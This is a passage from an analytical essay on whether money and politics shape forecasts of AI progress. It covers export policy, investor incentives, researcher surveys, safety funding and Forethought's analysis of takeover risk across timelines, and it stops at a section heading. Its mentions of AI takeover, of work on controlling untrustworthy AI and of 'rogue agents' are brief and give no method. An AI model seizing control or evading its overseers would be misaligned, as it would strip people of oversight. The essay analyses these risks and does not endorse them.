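Disappointment with GPT-5 probably did not contribute to President Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell its H20 chips to China, although Lovely's remark that Sacks's post came shortly before the decision makes it sound as if it did. The administration stopped the sales in April 2025, and Nvidia and its rival AMD announced in July that Washington would let them resume, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2025). GPT-5 had not been released by then. On August 11, Trump confirmed the price of that permission, which was 15% of the companies' revenue from those sales, down from the 20% he had originally wanted.

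It's unclear how much Trump's AI advisers influenced that price. Hashim cited reports that the White House's technology policy staff hadn't vetted the arrangement and that some officials were thinking of resigning over it.

In July, Sacks had already argued for looser export rules, saying that strict ones alienated allies and gave an opening to the Chinese chipmaker Huawei. "We don't want to create demand for Huawei," he said (The National, 2025). The administration also published its AI Action Plan that month, two weeks before GPT-5 came out.

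Krishnan, who helped write the plan, explained it at a conference in September. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump AI Advisor Touts Plan to Secure U.S. Leadership* (2025) lists his three aims for America, which are to build the data centres and power supply for training larger and larger models, to make sure its AI companies have the resources to compete, and to get the rest of the world to use American chips and models. He defended the H20 sales by saying the chips were older and much weaker than the ones Nvidia kept for American customers. He also said the administration didn't want California to set the rules for AI, though he accepted that some matters, such as testing standards, need government oversight.

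The next day Krishnan said of the race with China that "the metric is market share". Dario Amodei, at the same event, objected that selling chips to China would defeat this purpose, since even older chips help Chinese companies improve their models. Krishnan answered, in Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025), that American sales take revenue from Huawei and slow its progress. They disagreed about whether China gains more from the chips than Huawei loses from the competition, a question that would remain even if both men had the same timelines.

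Krishnan's plan doesn't depend on scaling hitting a wall, and it makes a national priority of building data centres for larger training runs, which nobody who thought scaling was finished would do. In July 2026, a few weeks after leaving the White House, he defended the same policies in Law Disrupted's *Inside White House AI Policy* while saying that "we are riding this exponent". If he supports the same policies whether progress is fast or slow, his forecast probably wasn't his main reason for them.

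He gave other reasons in that interview. He thought the Biden administration had focused purely on existential risk and had made it too hard for allies to get American technology. He said ambassadors from friendly countries complained to him at a summit in Paris that their governments couldn't buy technology an American teenager could use. He also thought that fifty sets of state rules would force start-ups to hire lawyers before they could launch a model. These are ordinary arguments for light regulation, and people made similar ones about the internet in the 1990s.

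Mowshowitz had already said that the policies came first, since the administration had made its deal to supply chips to the United Arab Emirates well before GPT-5 disappointed people. In his view, the launch was "super convenient" for officials who cared about market share, but it only gave them a new talking point.

The dates support him only up to a point. Mowshowitz also remarked that Sacks had been saying the same thing since he joined the administration. So Sacks's doubts about a take-off also predate GPT-5, and they may have helped to shape the policies. A think-tank researcher whom the Financial Times interviewed attributed the push to export American AI to "a different belief in the likelihood of a hard AGI take-off scenario". We can't tell from the timing of a product launch whether Sacks and Krishnan chose their policies because they doubted a take-off or came to doubt it because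 they liked the policies, though private messages from before they took office might show which.

Their careers offer a little more evidence. Krishnan was a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz from 2021 until November 2024, according to a critical profile in Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026). Lichtenberg (2025) reported in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate* that Sacks's firm, Craft Ventures, moved to sell its stakes in Meta and Elon Musk's xAI when Sacks began advising the White House. Those sales would reduce his financial interest in both companies. But both men had spent years among technology investors, who mostly dislike regulation, so they would have heard arguments against regulation more often than arguments for it.

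### Why a wall is a bad argument for an AI investor

It would be odd for AI investors to claim that AI has stopped improving. Suppose a venture capital firm owns part of an AI company worth $100 billion, and most of that value depends on the models getting better. If everyone came to believe that AI had hit a wall and the company lost half its value, its owners would lose $50 billion. At an interest rate of 5%, a safety law that cost the company $500 million a year forever would be equivalent to a single loss of about $10 billion, so the owners would be much better off with the law. They would gain from persuading people that AI had hit a wall only if a law threatened to stop development altogether.

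As one would expect, investors mostly deny the danger of AI rather than its progress. Andreessen did this in 2023. Mark Zuckerberg did it in a 6,500-word manifesto, which Hashim quotes in *America's sloppiness could boost China's AI race*. Zuckerberg complained that the talk among AI developers was "so filled with doom", but he also promised to deliver "superintelligence to everyone".

Nvidia's incentives are perhaps the hardest to balance. It sells the chips used for scaling, so it needs customers to believe that larger data centres will pay off. But the more powerful officials expect AI to become, the less willing they may be to let Nvidia sell those chips to China. Nvidia's safest message is that AI is enormously valuable and that fears about it are exaggerated. In July 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, warned Washington not to fall for "science fiction" about AI, according to Axios'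 *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026). At the time, officials were investigating whether Nvidia's Blackwell chips had reached China in violation of export rules.

Some of Nvidia's business partners have an interest in the same debate, and readers aren't always told. Hashim reported in August 2025 that Aaron Ginn had criticised export controls in the Wall Street Journal without disclosing that his company was an Nvidia partner.

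One reader of Mowshowitz's newsletter accused investors of saying that AGI is near when they want to put money into software and that it's far away when they want to sell hardware. This would be damning if the same people said both. A researcher could check by comparing records of what companies and investment funds tell potential investors with records of what they tell legislators. A fund that promised its backers AGI by 2028 and told a Senate committee in the same month that AGI was decades away would be an example. The August 2025 statements don't include a case like this.

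Some investors can profit from a milder kind of scepticism. *Long AI Short AGI*, an essay by an investor, argues against the theory that the first company to reach AGI will permanently leapfrog everyone else. It calls the theory "very convenient" for the few companies that have attracted hundreds of billions of dollars, and says "we're betting against it". Part of its evidence is that the price of GPT-4-quality answers had fallen in two years from about $30 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) to less than a dollar.

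A firm that invests in small companies building products on top of AI models wants those models to be cheap, good and easy to replace with a competitor's. It has no reason to want them to stop improving. In his post, Sacks described a very similar future, with many specialised products instead of one superintelligence "capturing all the value", which he called "great news for the startup ecosystem". If his background as an investor influenced the post, I would expect the influence to show in his confidence that no company would pull far ahead of the others.

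Investors sometimes forecast delays openly. Sequoia Capital, a large venture capital firm, predicted that 2026 would be a "Year of Delays" for data centres and AGI. Sequoia uses such judgements to invest its clients' money, so it has good reason to get them right, whatever it wants others to believe.

### Rival founders and critics of present harms

The founder of a company with a competing technology could profit if today's models hit a wall. Yann LeCun is the usual example. He left Meta in late 2025 and started AMI Labs to develop "world models", which learn to predict how a situation will change instead of which word comes next. Investors have less reason to fund an alternative if they think scaling language models will achieve the same goals. LeCun therefore gains if investors believe in a wall, at least while he is raising money.

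His reasons are technical. He thinks that text leaves out most of what people and animals know about the physical world, and that a system trained mainly to predict text will be bad at planning. He published a long proposal for a different kind of AI in 2022, more than three years before he had a company to finance, so the company can't have caused his opinion. It's much more likely that his opinion led him to start the company.

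The company might still make it harder for him to change his mind. But he also has a strong reason to get the answer right, since he will have spent years on the wrong technology if language models turn out to do everything world models were supposed to do. And he doesn't need a wall everywhere, because his investors might do very well even if language models kept improving at mathematics and programming but remained bad at controlling robots.

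Critics who focus on AI's present harms have no product to sell, but they compete with safety advocates for grants, newspaper space and legislators' time. A foundation that expects human-level AI in three years may put off funding work on biased hiring software. If it comes to see AGI as hype, it may fund that work first. When people doubt that human-level AI is near, these critics therefore stand to gain funding and attention that might otherwise go to safety advocates.

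The critics' own argument concerns the political effects of the forecasts. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argues that talk of AGI gives the technology a "veneer of inevitability". In its view, people assume that if one company doesn't build it, another will, which gives governments an excuse "to sit on their hands" while existing systems affect people's lives. The institute also complains that the American government, under both Biden and Trump, has acted as the industry's chief enabler.

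The institute's case doesn't depend much on a plateau. An algorithm that unfairly rejects job applicants does the same harm whether or not next year's models are better, and better models may lead more employers to use such algorithms. The critics need legislators to care about existing harms, and researchers have run experiments to test whether warnings of catastrophe make people care less about them. As with safety researchers, the best evidence that money had influenced the critics' forecasts would be people who changed their views after changing funders.

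### The backlash of September 2026

After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, critics of AI safety groups became much more active on X. President Trump called fears of AI taking over the world "a HOAX", and the White House shared a Pentagon account's demand for "Americanism, not effective altruism". Tyler Johnston wanted to know whether this was ordinary scepticism or an organised campaign. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026), published by the website Model Republic, he used keyword searches and AI tools to collect over 10,000 posts and identify dozens of accounts promoting the criticism.

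Johnston sorted the posts into nine lines of attack. Some called effective altruism a "doomer cult" or tied AI safety to the "woke left". Others criticised METR, or argued that existing liability law made new regulation unnecessary. All nine had circulated for some time, and all spiked just after Coxon resigned and Amodei published his essay on pacing AI.

Johnston concluded that much of the criticism came from an overlapping group of accounts with ties to the White House, the AI industry and political operatives working for them. They included Andreessen Horowitz and Innovation Council Action, a political group. According to Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*, Innovation Council Action has Sacks's blessing and planned to spend over $100 million on Republicans in the midterm elections. Johnston also linked the group to the *All-In* podcast, which Sacks co-hosts.

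This is useful evidence of who was posting, but weaker evidence of coordination. Johnston searched for accounts that were already promoting the attacks, so we can't tell from his sample what share of all criticism came from people with industry ties. Several of the busiest accounts had no known industry ties, and a few belonged to people on the left who regard safety fears as industry hype. The sudden spike is weak evidence of coordination for the same reason as Parker Thayer's finding about who first shared Coxon's thread. With 173 million views, the thread would have provoked plenty of replies without anyone organising them.

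Johnston's evidence also has little to do with a wall. The attacks he describes are about the motives of safety advocates and the need for new laws. Someone who expects AI to improve faster than ever could make all of them.

Model Republic also has an interest in the result. It belongs to The Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns for AI companies to take safety more seriously, and a finding that industry is behind the backlash helps that campaign. Johnston concedes that many well-funded groups are promoting warnings about AI and that they deserve scepticism too. A more convincing study would apply the same searches to both sides and have someone sort the posts without knowing which accounts wrote them.

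In November the site published stronger evidence that some people were being paid. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, by Philip Dowdell, identifies more than 80 influencers who had probably taken money to share articles favourable to the industry. Some of the articles defended chip sales to China and others attacked "AI doomers". Most of the posts didn't mention payment, but one was labelled as an advertisement and named Build American AI, a group connected to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and to Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz. Dowdell found links between other campaigns and Innovation Council Action. He infers most of the payments from patterns in the posts, but he has published the data, so people who don't share Model Republic's aims can check his inferences.

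## The case that incentives explain little of the disagreement

Many people in this dispute think that money and influence have little effect on anyone's forecast. On this view, safety advocates and their critics read the evidence differently and would still do so if nobody paid either group. The published arguments for this view mostly defend safety advocates, although some apply equally well to sceptics such as Yann LeCun.

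### Beliefs that came before the money

Alexander argues from the dates of Amodei's statements. In October 2013, Dario Amodei and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn that AI could wipe out humanity, took part in a discussion about how to prevent this. The record is 62 pages long. OpenAI and Anthropic didn't exist yet, and Amodei didn't work in technology. By 2017 he was an ordinary employee at OpenAI, and he said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety, and that he hoped to get them to cooperate instead.

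That year Amodei also hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested a coalition of AI companies that would eventually work with an international body. Hedley told the New Yorker that Greg Brockman of OpenAI kept returning to how to raise more money. Amodei's proposals of September 2026 look a lot like Hedley's, so it's hard to believe Amodei came up with them to help with a share sale.

Garrison Lovely of Obsolete made a similar argument about Sam Altman in December 2024. In February 2015, nearly a year before OpenAI's founding, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Lovely also asked an employee at a leading AI company whether the founders took this danger seriously. The employee had discussed it privately with nearly everyone relevant and thought the concern was usually genuine.

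These dates are evidence that incentives did not produce Amodei's and Altman's beliefs, just as LeCun's early doubts about language models are evidence that incentives did not produce his. But this evidence only helps explain where a belief came from, and an incentive can still affect how someone expresses the belief later.

By November 2023, for example, Altman was saying that he didn't think we would all go extinct, and the only danger he named in an essay the following September was disruption to the labour market. Lovely thinks investors, lawyers and the fear of regulation pushed the founders to sound more cheerful, though he allows that they may have changed their minds. One of Lovely's readers thought, more cynically, that Altman had used the fear of AI to win support for OpenAI and dropped it when it stopped being useful. Lovely and the reader disagree about whether Altman was sincere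 in 2015, but both think incentives affected what he said in public.

These early statements are also about how dangerous AI would be, while the accusation against safety advocates is about how soon it will arrive. Someone in 2013 could have believed that superintelligence would be extremely dangerous but fifty years away. To find out whether money has shortened Amodei's timelines, we would need the dates he gave in 2013 and a comparison with people who had no company to finance.

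Lovely made another comparison that doesn't rely on anyone's early beliefs. If talk of extinction helped sell technology, the largest technology companies should have done a lot of it. When he wrote, nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms, but Elon Musk was the only current leader of a Big Tech company who had explicitly called AI an existential risk. Satya Nadella of Microsoft had said he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast". Jeff Bezos of Amazon thought the idea of an AI overlord was overhyped.

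This is a good answer to the claim that the whole industry is running a campaign of fear, but it is less convincing about start-ups. Microsoft has plenty of other products to sell, while a new AI company has little to offer investors except the prospect that its technology will become extraordinarily powerful.

Selection would also produce early belief, so early belief doesn't rule it out. Imagine that 1,000 students thought about the future of AI in 2013 and 50 of them were worried. A donor then pays those 50 to work on the problem, while the other 950 go into other careers. Ten years later, nearly every full-time expert on AI catastrophe is worried about it. A journalist who investigates them will find that they all held their views before their first grant, and nobody will have lied or changed their mind for money. But the donor will still have had a large influence on which opinions the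 journalist hears.

Self-selection can greatly affect a group's average. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of people who attended an event at Harvard. Before the event, their median estimate was a 50% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad and permanent. The median among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 was 5%. Part of the gap probably has other causes, since the Harvard survey used slightly different wording, offered ranges of numbers as answers, and took place more than two years later, after AI had improved a lot. Still, the two groups could differ this much without anyone exaggerating.

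### Giving up equity

Giving up money is better evidence of sincerity than an old blog post. Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement. Alexander says refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity. Kokotajlo then started a nonprofit to warn about AI, and he puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%.

If he was buying a reputation, it would have had to bring him about $260,000 a year for ten years to make up for $2 million at 5% interest, on top of what he could have earned in another job. He also couldn't have known in 2024 how many people would listen to him.

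His refusal makes more sense if he believes what he says. A man who thinks he will probably be dead before he can spend much of his money loses little by giving it up. Someone who privately expected AI to plateau might also have valued OpenAI's shares less than other people did, but then he should have tried to keep them and sell them to someone more optimistic.

Other people have made similar choices. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found a nonprofit that works on alignment, or getting AI systems to do what people want. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in equity when he left Anthropic. Alexander says there are dozens more.

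We don't know how many people acted differently. Thousands have worked at the leading AI companies, and people who leave because they are bored, or stay because they think the danger is silly, don't make the news. A researcher could contact everyone who left OpenAI in a given year and ask why they left, how dangerous they think AI is and when they expect it to match human abilities. That would show whether people like Kokotajlo are typical of those who leave or only the ones we hear about.

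Either way, his refusal is evidence that he, at least, isn't deliberately exaggerating, but it doesn't show how he formed his beliefs. Someone who has spent years among people with short timelines could be sincere, give up a fortune, and still have misread the evidence.

### What researchers outside the companies think

Alexander also argues that AI experts without ties to the big companies are "just as concerned" as those who work there. He mentions Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun for their work on deep learning. Hinton has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 50%. He worked at Google until 2023, so he is an imperfect example of an outsider, but he quit to talk about the danger. LeCun, who runs a $3 billion AI company, says he isn't worried.

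The survey Alexander cites is better evidence of what most researchers think than the views of a few famous scientists. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports a 2024 survey of people who had published at leading AI venues. Alexander says most of them were academics without company affiliations. More than half of respondents thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority.

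AI Impacts is a research project led by Katja Grace with links to the AI safety community, so critics have looked hard at its methods. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains them, mostly by describing the 2023 survey, which was very similar. The project wrote to everyone it could reach who had published at any of five major AI conferences or in a leading journal, about 20,000 people. The invitation said the survey was about "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. AI Impacts offered to pay people for their time, to attract researchers with no particular interest in the subject. About 15% (2,778 people) took part.

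Each respondent received one of three versions of the extinction question, chosen at random. One asked about the next hundred years, one asked about humans failing to control AI, and one had neither restriction. Almost all respondents also answered a question about "extremely bad outcomes". The median answer was 5% on three of these four questions and 10% on the other.

The low response rate is the most common complaint. A reader who commented on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that researchers who weren't worried about AI had been less likely to open the survey. Suppose only a quarter of all AI researchers would give extinction a chance of 10% or more, and 30% of them respond, compared with 10% of their colleagues. The overall response rate would be 15%, as it was in 2023, but half of the answers would come from the worried quarter.

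The best reply from AI Impacts is that the median was also 5% among respondents who said they had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. These people are unlikely to have filled in a long survey to promote a cause. Only about 10% of all respondents called the subject a particular interest, so safety researchers can't have moved the median very far, even if every one who was invited took part.

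The wording of the survey questions may be a bigger problem. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to answer them. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". A question about extinction may lead people to think extinction is worth worrying about, even if they had never considered it before.

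AI Impacts itself cites a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, who told some people the odds of various unlikely events, such as one in 300,000 for being killed by lightning, and then asked for the chance of extinction in the form "1 in X". The answers were lower by a factor of nearly a million. AI Impacts replies that nobody seems to have repeated this result, and that a researcher who meant one in a million could have written 0% or 1% instead of 5%. That reply is reasonable, but relying on the exact figure would still be unwise. The surveys do show that many AI researchers don't dismiss the danger, whoever employs them.

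The surveys are much less helpful to advocates with short timelines. The researchers in the 2023 survey gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that this was 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey, but 2047 was still more than twenty years away. Most of these researchers took the danger seriously without thinking it was close. AI Impacts gave its 2024 results the subtitle "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", so the gap between the researchers and these advocates has presumably narrowed.

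The same survey may contain the best evidence that people can disagree enormously for reasons unrelated to money. AI Impacts randomly chose some of the researchers to answer a different question, about when it would be possible to automate every occupation completely. The two questions sound much alike, since an occupation is made of tasks, but the date for a 50% chance was 2116, which is 69 years later. Because the assignment was random, the researchers' employers and grants can't explain the difference. If a change of wording can move the date that far, two honest people who pay attention to different benchmarks could easily differ by ten or twenty years.

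Alexander's claim that outsiders are *just as* concerned as insiders goes beyond what the survey shows. Supporting it would require asking the same question of a random sample of people at the AI companies. The closest available evidence is *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement in which 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to help develop ways of slowing AI down if that becomes necessary. Its signatories include the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic, but we don't know how many of their colleagues saw the statement and decided not to sign it.

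Researchers in general may have become more worried since 2024. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced models. If that result is representative, donations to safety groups can't be the main source of the concern, because most AI researchers don't work for safety groups.

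Surveys like these are also less prone to selection bias than a list of famous names, because AI Impacts chose people by what they had published, not by their views on the danger. Some bias remains, since people who expect a lot from AI are probably more likely to become AI researchers. The profession as a whole may therefore overestimate how fast the field will move.

### Reasons to play progress down

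Safety advocates also have reasons to make progress sound slower than it is, which the accusation against them leaves out. Some worry that if they convince investors that human-level AI is coming soon, the investors will put more money into building it, which would leave less time to prepare for the danger. An advocate with this worry might keep quiet about an impressive result or emphasise the long end of her forecast.

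One researcher who took this risk has described the result. He appears to be Ben West of METR, since he calls himself the corresponding author of a paper that had probably prompted the worry. He had feared that publishing it would attract investment, but he doesn't think it did. The investors who contacted him seemed to take "short timelines" to mean that AI companies would earn a hundred times as much in five years. Most of their firms were too small to invest in the leading AI companies, so they wanted to fund start-ups that build products on existing models.

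He had also met very few people who thought AI companies could set up a global totalitarian state within five years and weren't bothered by it. In his experience, getting people to take short timelines seriously was "very close to synonymous with getting them to care about AI risk".

If West is right, this argument is partly self-defeating. Safety advocates have less reason to hide fast progress, because news of it does little to speed up the race. They also have more reason to publicise it, because the news wins people over to their cause. West meant his comment to reassure other advocates, but a critic could quote it as evidence that short timelines help recruitment.

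This is only one person's experience, as he says. The people who contact an AI safety researcher are probably more interested in safety than most investors. He also noticed no jump in Nvidia's share price when his paper came out, but that isn't a sensitive test. Nvidia was already worth trillions of dollars, so the paper could have brought a billion dollars into AI over the following year without visibly affecting the share price.

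Coxon thinks people inside the AI companies also play the danger down. In the thread announcing his resignation, reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to "sound sensible" in the press and express fear in private. Such a mismatch would reveal a dishonest forecaster, but critics expect forecasters to exaggerate the danger in public, and Coxon describes the reverse. He was talking about danger more than dates, though, and we have only his word for it, which the executives' emails would confirm or refute.

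A safety group that hopes to brief a legislator again in ten years also has a good reason not to exaggerate, because failed warnings would hurt its reputation. For example, a legislator might start out thinking that a group is equally likely to be careful or alarmist. She might also think that when a careful group warns that something will happen within two years, it happens half the time, and that an alarmist group is right only one time in ten. If the group gives such a warning and nothing happens, the chance that it is careful falls from 50% to about 36%. After a second failed warning, it falls to about 24%.

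The fear of losing credibility over a false alarm should restrain deliberate exaggeration much more than sincere overconfidence. Someone who warns of catastrophe but privately expects to be running the same charity in 2040 will care about how its 2026 predictions look by then. Someone who sincerely expects the world to end by 2030 has little reason to protect a reputation for later, and might think it better to sound the alarm now and risk looking foolish.

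A forecaster can also lose credibility without being wrong. In March 2025 Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, argued there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030. He recalls in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that many readers accused him of falling for hype from AI executives. He now thinks his numbers for the end of 2026 were too low. If readers punish forecasts for sounding extreme long before anyone can check them, forecasters who want to look respectable will be tempted to give later dates than they believe.

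All of these reasons for caution are real, but nobody has measured them against the rewards for raising alarm. A charity might worry about its credibility in ten years and still worry more about next year's budget. Incentives in both directions make it harder to predict which way advocates would be biased, but they don't necessarily cancel out.

### Whether the danger has to be near

People would have less reason to distort their forecasts if the policies they support didn't depend on those forecasts. The argument that AI could be catastrophic doesn't strictly depend on when human-level AI arrives. AI Impacts found that most researchers gave catastrophe a chance of 5% or more while expecting human-level AI around 2047. But advocates also have to decide what should be done and when, and those decisions depend a good deal on the date.

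*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) is the most careful attempt to work this out. It was published by Forethought, a research group that studies how the world should prepare for very advanced AI. The paper tries to estimate how much good someone could do if AI became able to do all AI research without people at the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, leaving aside how likely each date is.

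One way to do good is to make an AI takeover less likely. The value of this depends on how much someone can reduce the risk and on how well things would go without a takeover. Avoiding a takeover is worth less if a dictator would seize control of the world soon afterwards.

Forethought's two authors made separate estimates of how likely things are to go very well once the world has avoided a takeover. They multiplied the chances of:

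- avoiding a situation in which fewer than twenty people control almost everything
- avoiding other catastrophes, such as a war or an engineered pandemic
- having enough people in power whose values are good, or would become good if they thought carefully
- avoiding later mistakes, such as settling on the wrong values too soon

One author's numbers multiply to 0.21 for 2027 (0.76 × 0.97 × 0.57 × 0.50) and 0.27 for 2035 (0.80 × 0.96 × 0.65 × 0.55). On these figures, reducing the risk of a takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario does as much good as reducing it by 1.3 points in the 2027 scenario. The other author's numbers were much lower for both years but gave a similar ratio of about 1.5.

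The authors think experienced researchers and policy experts who can start immediately could reduce the risk by more than this extra amount if AI arrives early, so these people should concentrate on short timelines. Donors should focus on timelines closer to 2035, because new organisations need time to hire and train people before they can use a lot of money well. Work on making the future go well after the world has avoided a takeover probably matters most if AI is more than ten years away.

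A donor who agreed with Forethought would still fund work against AI takeover if she expected the danger in eight years rather than one, and she might give more. Forethought also thinks outreach to students and support for early-career politicians are more valuable if timelines are longer.

Forethought calls its note rough and says the ranking might have been different if the authors had made their estimates on another day. More importantly, even its longest scenario has AI taking over AI research by 2045. Someone who thinks scaling has permanently stopped producing progress, and that no other method will restart it, would find little in the note to persuade her to give anything.

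Forethought also thinks that a takeover is probably less likely if AI takes longer to arrive. Progress would tend to be slower then, so institutions would have more time to react, and researchers would know more. An emergency law that makes sense in 2026 could reasonably wait if the emergency is in 2045, and legislators would probably write a better one after seeing how the technology develops. Research that takes twenty years can't wait in the same way. So longer timelines seriously weaken the case for strict rules now but leave the case for safety research mostly intact.

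Some advocates act as though AI will arrive early even when they think early arrival is unlikely, because urgent work has to be done now if the danger is near, while slower work can wait if it is far away. Someone who gives AI a 20% chance of arriving before 2030 might sensibly spend most of her time on that possibility. If she also talks about it most of the time, people will think she has a much shorter timeline than she does.

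This caution has support outside the AI safety movement. The Council on Foreign Relations asked 350 foreign policy experts what they expected AI and its governance to look like in 2035. *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* reports that they disagreed about almost everything, but almost all thought governments were failing to keep up. People can think governments should be better prepared without agreeing on a forecast.

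### Whether a plateau makes a pause cheaper

Some safety advocates want to pause the development of more powerful models. The main drawback of a pause is lost progress, but if scaling has stalled, pausing larger training runs shouldn't sacrifice much. Anyone who thinks scaling is finished should therefore have little objection to banning it, apart from the cost of enforcement and a general dislike of giving governments new powers.

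If AI progress stalled, a pause would achieve very little, because companies wouldn't be about to build anything more dangerous. It would be useful mainly as insurance against an unexpected breakthrough. The people who most want a pause want it because they expect fast progress, but the faster the progress, the more a pause would give up.

The length of tasks that AI can do gives a rough idea of how far a company would fall behind if it paused alone. At the recent rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, a company that stopped for six months would fall behind its competitors by a factor of about 3.2. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, the factor would be about 1.8. If progress had stopped completely, the company wouldn't fall behind at all.

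The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked for an international effort because, they wrote, companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down on their own. They also based their request on the possibility that AI will soon automate AI research and that progress will then speed up beyond anyone's control. A reader who expected a plateau could agree that a way to slow AI down would be nice to have, but would have no reason to hurry.

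Some of AI's benefits come from existing models, so a badly written pause could reduce them even during a plateau. For example, a law that limited the total computing power a company could use might stop it from serving its existing models to more customers. Limiting only the training of new models would avoid most of that problem.

### Whether the case against regulation needs a wall

Opponents of regulation can make most of their arguments just as well if AI keeps improving quickly. President Trump did so in September 2026, when he rejected calls for a slowdown. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). He wanted to keep America's lead over China, though he said guardrails were possible.

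The more powerful AI becomes, the more a country stands to lose by letting a rival build it first. Someone who worries mainly about China could become more opposed to a slowdown after seeing evidence of fast progress. Safety advocates would answer that winning the race doesn't help if the winner can't control what it has built. The two sides disagree about whether AI can be controlled, and a new benchmark score won't do much to resolve that.

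People who expect scaling to continue can also complain that fifty different sets of state rules would burden small companies, or fear that regulation will protect the largest companies from competition. The concern about competition is even more important if AI is about to become extremely powerful, because it then matters more who is allowed to build it.

Some arguments against regulation do get weaker as AI gets stronger. One is that the courts can deal with any harm after it happens. This works reasonably well when the company can afford to pay for the harm. But a company that causes a trillion dollars' worth of damage will go bankrupt long before it has compensated everyone, so the threat of a lawsuit won't make it careful enough. Lawsuits would be impossible after human extinction.

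The argument that governments can wait and see depends most on slow progress. It usually takes years to pass a law, set up an agency and hire people who understand the technology. If human-level AI is twenty years away, legislators can spend five of them watching and still have time to act. If it's three years away, waiting for clear evidence of danger may mean acting too late. An official who opposes new rules because of China or the cost to start-ups has little need to believe that scaling will stall.

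## Where each side's money comes from and whether it depends on scaling

In October 2026 Nirit Weiss-Blatt counted $2.879 billion in funding for groups concerned with existential risk from AI. Her count was half a billion dollars in 2023 and had passed $1 billion by late 2025. According to Fortune (2025), the main donors she named in late 2025 included Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum.

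About $2.034 billion of the new total, or 71%, comes from Moskovitz's foundation, Coefficient Giving. The total includes projections as well as past grants, so it overstates what these donors had given by October, at least for the grants it covers. It also leaves out about $868 million, so it may understate their past and planned giving combined. If none of the omitted money came from Coefficient, including it would lower the foundation's share to 54%.

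Coefficient Giving's own figures provide a rough check on Weiss-Blatt's $2.034 billion. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the head of its AI safety grantmaking reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects more than $1 billion in 2026. Together, these come to about $1.52 billion. Adding the funding Weiss-Blatt counted up to 2023, most of which came from the same foundation, brings the sum to about $2.02 billion.

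The match may be partly coincidence, because the two counts don't cover exactly the same kinds of grant. But it suggests that her total includes all of the giving Coefficient projected for 2026. If so, about half of the money she attributes to the foundation was projected for a single year that wasn't over when she published.

A grant commitment can also cover several years of payments. Coefficient recently recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that may not be trustworthy. Epoch will get about $23 million a year, but a total based on commitments can include the whole $68 million in 2026.

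Different ways of counting may also explain why Coefficient's public figures don't add up. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that the foundation was on track to give away $2 billion this year across all its causes. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that roughly half of that is for global health charities. Adding more than $1 billion for AI safety and more than $150 million for protection against pandemics brings the total to over $2 billion, not counting what the foundation spends on farm animals, another of its causes.

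Even the full $2.879 billion, which covers more than a decade of giving, is small compared with the AI industry. By May 2026, Anthropic alone was selling that much about every three weeks.

It's also a poor measure of spending on public alarm, which is how David Sacks used the earlier total. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research led by Geoffrey Irving. In 2025 Coefficient's technical safety team gave $157 million through more than 200 grants. Researchers who receive this money have salaries to protect and may still talk to journalists and legislators, but the money pays for their research, not for advertising.

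Weiss-Blatt is right that one foundation, Coefficient, dominates AI safety funding. By rough public estimates, it supplied about 70% of AI safety grants in 2025. Its share may fall below 60% in 2026 as other funders expand, including Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns part of OpenAI. Coefficient has acknowledged the problem and asked other funders to correct its blind spots.

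### Donors who own AI shares

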